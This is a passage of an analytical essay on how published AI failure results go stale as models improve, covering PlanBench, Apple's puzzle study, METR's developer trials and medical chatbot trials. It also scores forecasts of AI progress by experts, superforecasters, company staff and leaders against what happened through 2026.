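Rivals and independent testers have some reason to check a company's capability claims, but few people gain anything by checking whether an old failure still happens. Bowman observed in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers tend to repeat published successes, but not published failures, on each new generation of models. A failure can therefore stay in the literature long after models have overcome it.

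Repeating the test helps show whether the finding was right for the model tested, whether it held for the best model of the day, and whether the paper's conclusion was broader than either finding supports. The answers differ among the best-known cases. Those cases attracted attention because they were controversial, so they are a poor guide to how many published failures would disappear on a newer model.

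### Bowman on underclaiming

Bowman's word for understating is *underclaiming*. In one of the main examples, from 2017, Jia and Liang altered reading-comprehension passages in ways that fooled computers but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original passages and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019 a newer model had scored 69 on that set. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Jia and Liang were right about the models they tested, but people who cited them exaggerated the result.

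Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on how language models work and fail from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The choice of model can change the conclusion. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could easily have used instead, scored 96%.

If researchers build a test set only from questions that a model got wrong, that model will score zero on it however good it is, and similar models will also do badly. Bowman therefore proposed that anyone describing a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

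Bowman blamed much of the problem on researchers overcorrecting for hype. One reply was that academics run down existing methods even in fields without hype, because a paper that proposes a fix needs a problem to solve. It added that some authors copy a citation without checking which model it concerned. Bowman accepted much of this reply, which does not refute the examples. The reply is also consistent with the later audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, which found that papers with negative conclusions did not test models further behind the frontier than other papers did.

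### Planning

In automated planning, a program must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as delivering packages with a fleet of trucks. Software can check any proposed plan, so there is little room to argue about whether a model succeeded. PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tests for language models, comes from a 2022 paper by Valmeekam and colleagues originally titled "Large language models still can't plan".

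Two years later, members of the same group tested OpenAI's o1 on PlanBench in "LLMs still can't plan; can LRMs?" (LRM stands for large reasoning model). The model did significantly better than earlier models, as Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues noted in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025).

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) later ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. PlanBench's tasks in Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new test used up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The researchers wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, gave the models no tools, and compared the models with specialized planning programs. They also made a version of every task with random strings in place of all the meaningful names, so that a model could not take hints from words like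 "truck".

| Model or program | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best specialized program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro led overall, but its results varied widely by domain. It beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four, including one about planetary rovers, where it solved 16 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The specialized programs also typically need only seconds on one ordinary processor core, while the language models need far more computing power and energy.

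Familiarity with the puzzles does not seem to explain the result. In its visible reasoning, Gemini often recognized four of the eight domains despite the random names, and never recognized the other four. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group with the random names than without them. If it had relied mainly on remembering known puzzles, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it did not recognize.

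Newer models have also nearly solved parts of PlanBench itself. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four of PlanBench's task sets without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with the paper's added planning software, so a recent model can still fail if the tester uses it the wrong way.

The early finding was right for the models tested. GPT-3.5's score of zero is consistent with it, and so is the poor score of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without a reasoning mode. The finding stopped holding for the best models once companies trained them to reason. "Cannot plan" was too broad a claim about language models in general, though Valmeekam's group deserves credit for retesting it themselves. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) accepts that leading models now match strong planning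 programs on standard tasks. Finding the shortest possible plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say specialized programs still have a decisive advantage there.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published tests of reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

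Every model did well on easy versions, but accuracy fell to nearly zero on harder ones. Near the difficulty where this happened, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. Its strongest objection was that the models had received zeros on some impossible puzzles, since six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in a revised version, calling them "less suitable" for testing planning, but replied that their models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

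Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space to write their answers. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, and each move takes about ten tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not 13. This objection is weak because the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged the early failures but suggested that models stop writing before they reach the limit. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake in an eight-disk puzzle typically came at about move 40 of 255, so stopping early cannot be the whole explanation.

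Lawsen asked models to solve the 15-disk puzzle by writing a short program instead of listing the moves, and several did so with very high accuracy. Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials to draw a firm conclusion. The program is also a standard exercise that models have probably seen in training, as Shojaee and colleagues pointed out when explaining why they did not allow tools.

A small, constant error rate better explains the sudden drop in accuracy on Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting all *T* moves right is *p*^*T*.

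| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 1.7% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time appears to collapse between five and eight disks, though its reasoning is no worse at eight than at five. Each added disk doubles the number of moves, so cutting the error rate tenfold delays the collapse by only about three disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reproduced the collapse with randomly labeled disks, which rules out memorized solutions, and found that the results fit a buildup of small errors.

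A constant error rate does not explain all of the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, and an 11-move River Crossing puzzle is too short for rare mistakes to matter much.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available when Apple's paper came out. The model worked through Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that length limits could not matter, but it still struggled from about eight disks. In River Crossing, it easily solved the small cases with a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that the models in Apple's paper had failed. It also solved 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, probably because few sequences of moves work.

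Apple's finding was therefore right about Tower of Hanoi, both for the models tested and for at least one of the best models of the day. Its River Crossing result was partly an artifact of impossible puzzles, and the rest did not hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conclusion about fundamental barriers went well beyond either result. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that their puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". In the planning test, GPT-5 later produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps without tools, so failing after 100 moves is not a general limit on language models.

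Later work has found that the limit still exists, but at higher levels of difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of its attempts and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%, and both stayed reliable on River Crossing. But success still fell sharply on the harder levels, and almost every model failed at Sudoku. One of the six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more than a year old.

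Utsho and colleagues concluded that current reasoning models rely on "brittle, heuristic" strategies. They assumed that a model following a real algorithm would get worse gradually, and that a sudden collapse would point to pattern matching. But their own formula for Tower of Hanoi, the *p*^*T* calculation above, produces a sudden collapse even when the model follows the right algorithm with occasional slips.

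Software around a model can keep such slips from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits Tower of Hanoi into small steps and spreads them across many language model calls. The system made more than a million moves, about the number needed for 20 disks, without a mistake.

### METR's trial with software developers

METR's best-known negative result came from a study of experienced open-source developers using AI between February and June 2025. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The main tools were the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading coding models at the time.

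Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Economists had predicted that AI would shorten the work by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who between them worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

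| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR calls its data only very weak evidence about how much the speedup has grown. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

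Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to 60 of them and halves the time for the other 40, so it would save 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds 30 of those 40 tasks from the trial, the trial will find a saving of only 7% on the 70 that remain.

The same problem may have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. The slowdown could therefore have been smaller across the developers' full workload, or absent, since the interval came close to zero.

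Some problems in the second trial are harder to correct for. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could not easily say how long each task took, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, puts METR's overall estimate at a 6% speedup and estimates speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the mix of tasks and developers. The higher values come from assumptions that deliberately favor AI.

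METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. This is plausible because the missing tasks were mostly ones where developers expected AI to help. But METR also bases this view on conversations with developers, and its first trial showed that people judge their own speedup badly.

The original finding was probably right for these developers and tools, though the missing tasks leave some doubt. It may not have held for long. The participant wrote that later models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3 needed vastly less guidance, and warned that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. METR limited its claim to experienced open-source developers in early 2025, so it was mainly people citing the trial who overextended it to AI and programming in general. The second trial is also becoming outdated, because it tested tools from late 2025.

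In these cases, the understatement of AI capabilities does not split neatly between universities and industry. The broad claim about barriers to reasoning came from Apple, and the finding of a slowdown came from METR, which is neither a company laboratory nor a university. Academics in Britain, Brazil and Sweden produced the strongest correction of the claim that language models cannot plan.

### Medical advice from chatbots

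Sometimes nobody has repeated the test, and a different model might not change the result. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of people using chatbots for health advice. According to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, the AI often gave wrong advice, mostly because of how users asked their questions.

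The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose objected that the trial covered only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time the trial came out, ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2. GPT-4o was then 21 months old, the median age that Bin Tareaf and colleagues found for models in randomized medical trials.

Roose is right that the trial cannot show how well GPT-5.2 would have done. But if the main problem was the questions, a more knowledgeable model might not fix it. Suppose half of users give a chatbot the facts it needs, it advises 90% of them correctly, and everyone else gets bad advice. Then 45% of users get good advice. A model that always advises correctly when it has the facts would raise this only to 50%. A model that is no better at medicine, but asks better follow-up questions and so gets the facts from 80% of users, would raise it to 72%.

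Newer models may well be better at asking for relevant facts, but testing this would require repeating the trial with real people, because written cases already contain those facts. There is no particular reason to doubt the finding for the three models tested, but nobody knows whether it held for the best model available at the time. The title refers to "LLMs" in general, which three models cannot represent, although a finding about how people describe their symptoms could still apply to newer models.

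Axios gives a second example, a study led by a Brown University researcher, which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The study used models including GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku. A newer model might follow the standards better, but an objection that applies to any unlicensed therapist would apply whichever model was used.

### A failure that lasted

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) found a failure that persists in much newer models. Their task uses a hidden formula made of many small logical terms. The model sees the first *g* terms and 32 examples of the formula's output, and has to work out the next term. It must first calculate and cancel out what the known terms contribute to each example, so the calculation gets longer as *g* increases. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right less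 than 0.5% of the time.

The formulas are random, so a model cannot have memorized them, and every puzzle has exactly one right answer. Koplow and colleagues also checked that the puzzle is solvable, which avoids the mistake in Apple's River Crossing test. A conventional program with the same information keeps finding the next term as *g* grows, while programs that ignore either the known terms or the examples fail.

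They tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both with high reasoning effort:

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Sol's last score leaves out four attempts that ended in server errors. Counting them as failures would lower the score from 96% to 88%, still far above Sol's 1% without tools.

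The models could have benefited from the chance to revise their work as well as from running code. To separate the two effects, Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models solve one step by running code, then turned this ability off for the next step. The models could still see their successful program and revise their answer three times, but they did no better than guessing, so they needed the computer to carry out the calculation.

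This finding is clearly right for the models tested. It is less certain for the very best models, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra by the time Koplow and colleagues finished the current version of their paper. A stronger model might last longer before failing, as the larger models did in their tests. Their main conclusion stays close to the evidence, since it is about models working without tools, and they also tested the same models with tools. People who use Sol or Opus with code execution may never notice the weakness, and a published result from tests without it could be true but badly underestimate what the same model can do.

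## Surveys and scored forecasts

Someone who mostly reads about the failures of old models could reasonably expect slower progress than someone who tries each new model months before its release. Surveys can show whether academics and company staff forecast progress differently, and comparing their forecasts with what later happens shows whose were closer.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. About once a month, panelists answer five or six questions on subjects such as benchmark scores and the use of AI at work, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report on the first three surveys. In all, 339 experts completed at least one of them:

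| Group | Experts | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors |
| Industry professionals | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Most work at organizations such as RAND and Brookings |

The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

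Murphy and colleagues did not find the pattern described in popular accounts, in which company staff expect fast progress and economists doubt it. They compared every pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance alone.

These groups are small, so the tests could easily miss a real difference. If two groups of about 70 people differed as much as experts and the public did on average, the tests would detect the difference only about a third of the time, by a standard approximation. That is still far more than 7.8%, so the professions are probably closer to one another than experts are to the public. The large disagreements are within professions. A quarter of experts gave AI a chance above 81% of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter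 gave it a chance below 30%.

The result is much weaker evidence about frontier companies. If those 20 employees expected much faster progress than the professors, and everyone else in industry agreed with the professors, the difference between the industry and computer science groups would be only about a quarter of the difference between the employees and the professors. Comparing the 20 employees directly with the 41 professors would not help much either. That comparison would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the employee gave the faster forecast in about 72% of random pairs of one employee and one professor.

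Staff at leading AI laboratories were also less likely to take part, making up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year, which may not tempt someone on a frontier company's salary, and some employees may worry about revealing secrets through their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues' main results barely changed when they gave more weight to the lab staff who did respond, but this weighting cannot correct for employees who stayed away because they knew something unusual.

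### Dates for AGI

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's valuable tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. More than half of the panel would also have to agree that such a system exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median date of 2047.

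The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, leaving out the 20% chance that it does not. On that assumption, experts put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is halfway between those two figures, so the overall median is about 2057.

According to Murphy and colleagues, leaders of frontier companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Definitions account for some of the difference from LEAP's forecasts. A company might have a system that meets LEAP's standard for months before selling it, and a system that beats most professionals at 80% of their tasks would fail LEAP's test but might meet a chief executive's definition. The leaders also disagree with one another. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in five to ten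 years, "possibly the lower end of that".

The same survey had a question with a much earlier deadline, the end of 2026. Panelists forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach by then, at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

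Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since February 24, so some of them had probably seen most of the year's expected progress before the panelists received the question. But the panelists could have forecast faster progress from public information alone. The experts seem to have relied on the older trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April becomes 3.4 hours by the end of December, exactly the experts' median. Doubling every four months, as more recent estimates suggest, would give 6.4 hours.

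### How much the wording matters

In another question, the institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. On average, experts expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one.

Murphy and colleagues at first reported these figures as probabilities, as if experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a November 2025 EA Forum post, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate, expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway, and answer 23%. The institute corrected its wording that December.

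The post also argued that the slow scenario assumed too much progress, which might nudge panelists toward faster forecasts. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. In mathematics, at least, AI has already surpassed the slow scenario, which has AI systems that "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems" in 2030. AI systems solved two Millennium Prize Problems in 2026.

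Small changes in wording can move forecasts by decades. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. A machine that is better than people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from how respondents understood the questions.

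A third survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is often cited as the academic answer to company optimism. More than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the optimism of company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems pointing toward AGI "are coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that it could arrive as early as 2026. The two positions are compatible, because a researcher can think that scaling alone will fail and still expect AGI by 2030 through the new methods that companies are also looking for. Nobody can score the respondents' prediction, because people will disagree about whether a system trained to reason step by step counts as a scaled-up version of the old approach.

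### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues published the results that October in *The AI expectations gap* (2026). Some additional figures come from a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
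| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |

The two groups had similar views of what AI can already do. They also agreed about how the economy works, since in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own job expected higher unemployment. According to the Korean summary, Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI's abilities, not in their theories of the labor market. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves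 contributed most to that difference.

Different jobs could explain much of the gap in answers to the questions about people's own work. For example, everyone might agree that by 2030 AI will handle 90% of work done on a computer and no physical work. If Anthropic's staff spend 85% of their time on computer work and the average American worker spends 30%, the staff would then answer 77% and the public 27%, close to the survey's figures. Different jobs cannot explain the gap on the question about a Nobel-level discovery, which means the same thing to an engineer and a nurse.

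The staff already look closer to the truth on that question. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but most people would consider a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a comparable achievement, and Claude helped to find one three months after the survey. The staff may have had a hint of this, because Anthropic announced its partial result on the hypothesis in the month of the survey and some employees presumably knew about it earlier.

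Anthropic's survey of 10,980 adults doesn't compare company researchers with academic ones, because it probably included hardly any AI professors. LEAP includes professors but few employees of frontier AI companies. Asking LEAP's computer scientists the questions from Anthropic's survey would be an easy way to fill the gap.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and biology to forecast threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that events had settled by then. Overall, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical superforecaster or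 expert did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

On AI, both groups were much too slow. The table gives the probability they assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
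| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less wrong. That could reflect knowledge of AI, or just a habit of expecting fast progress in one's own field. The questions on climate technology suggest that the habit matters, because experts also expected faster progress there and were more wrong than the superforecasters. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also predicted almost twice as much carbon capture as superforecasters did, and both predictions were more than 30 times too high.

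Forecasters who did well on the 38 short-term questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than those who did badly. The institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Given this result, being right about benchmarks in 2025 is a weak reason to trust someone's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### Forecasts for 2025

A year-end review by Epoch AI covers a more enthusiastic group. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast AI's progress over 2025. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

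| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
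| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters had no special access to unreleased models, yet they were almost exactly right about two of the five benchmarks and too high on another. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress than the rest but were no more accurate.

Some of the errors came from wrong guesses about what companies would disclose. Many forecasters thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on Cybench, because a model that wins hacking contests might attract regulators' attention, but the companies published them. This is weak evidence against the theory that companies withhold their most alarming results, although Cybench scores might have been even higher if companies had published everything.

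Old data also contributed to the error. The survey's organizers gave a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. A few months' delay in public information therefore explains about 40% of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

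The best-known detailed forecast of the period is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence within three years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, an event the scenario puts 12 months away would take about 18 months.

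The percentage depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average the predictions. They grouped similar predictions first, which gave a lower grade than counting every prediction equally, a method that yields a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They also disclosed an error in the original scenario's graph of time horizons. Models in 2025 kept pace with the forecast the graph was meant to show, but progressed at only two-thirds of the pace it actually showed.

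### The last 18 months

LEAP panelists have underestimated AI on most of the questions that events have begun to settle:

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
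| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts: 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Solved in September 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The first two benchmark results should be read with some caution. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath in June 2026 probably made a score of 94% easier to reach than when the experts made their forecast. The LiveCodeBench Pro figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out there that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, so one problem more or less would move the score by about seven points. Neither issue comes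 close to explaining why experts expected this much progress to take five years.

In their written reasons, panelists who gave AI a high chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem often cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one and might do so within a year and a half. Those who gave AI a low chance mostly ignored his claim or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. About 20 months after Hassabis spoke, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which DeepMind had been working on. Hassabis was wrong about the company and slightly wrong about the date, but panelists who took his claim seriously made better forecasts than those who did not.

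Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined LEAP in August 2025, used many of these results to rank forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who assumed that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

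Todd compared forecasts with outcomes on benchmarks, mathematics, revenue and the use of AI at work, starting with Todd's own. Two of five formal forecasts from LEAP were clearly wrong, both predicting slower progress than occurred. Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' predictions, and had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Todd did better on the time horizon, predicting six hours for the end of 2026.

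Todd has a stake in finding that company leaders were nearly right, because that finding also defends an article Todd published in March 2025. The article argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused it of repeating company hype. The detailed account of Todd's own errors makes the finding more credible, but Todd was still free to choose which forecasts and leaders to count.

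When AI beats almost every forecast, the group that expected the most progress will rank as the most accurate, whatever its reasons. If four groups who know nothing about AI guess scores of 20%, 30%, 40% and 100%, and the result is 94%, the group that guessed 100% ranks first. A stronger test would include periods or subjects in which progress was slower than people expected. Todd mentions one such subject, the wider economy, where AI had not yet had large effects on growth or employment. Most forecasters got this right, and anyone who expected mass unemployment by now was wrong.

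AI's progress in mathematics surprised many researchers, including those at OpenAI. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of this kind. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make rapid progress on such problems, and Gary Marcus, a scientist known for criticizing claims about AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI's researchers did not expect their model to solve any of the Millennium problems it tried.

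### What company leaders got wrong

Todd's "slightly" understates how late some of the leaders' promises are. When a promise takes three times as long as forecast, the error grows with the length of the forecast. Six months becomes at most 18 months, but four years becomes 12 years.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much harsher verdict. By August 2026 this website had settled five well-known predictions and found one hit, the olympiad gold medal. It marked four as misses:

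- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete.
- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months.
- Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The score of one in five comes from a very short list. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme, so the list is biased toward misses. Todd's questions, by contrast, cover areas where AI did unusually well. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly compare leaders' statements with their panel's forecasts, because the leaders never answered the same questions. Leaders also rarely give probabilities, so readers cannot tell a bold guess from a confident one.

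Musk's forecast was clearly wrong, but Altman's is harder to judge. Lifland and Kokotajlo had made a similar prediction, that AI systems in 2025 would work more like employees. They graded it "fairly accurate" because of coding agents, although another forecaster was marked wrong based on the same year's agents.

Amodei's forecast is the most useful for understanding how access to internal models affects forecasts. He was talking about code in general, and by September 2025 AI was nowhere near writing 90% of it. Amodei runs a company whose programmers were among the first to use its new coding models, and he may have mistaken what was happening there for what would soon happen everywhere. Leaders who see their lab's newest models learn what those models can do, but they learn much less about how quickly a bank or a hospital will start using them, and may even be misled about it.

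### Whether access explains the difference

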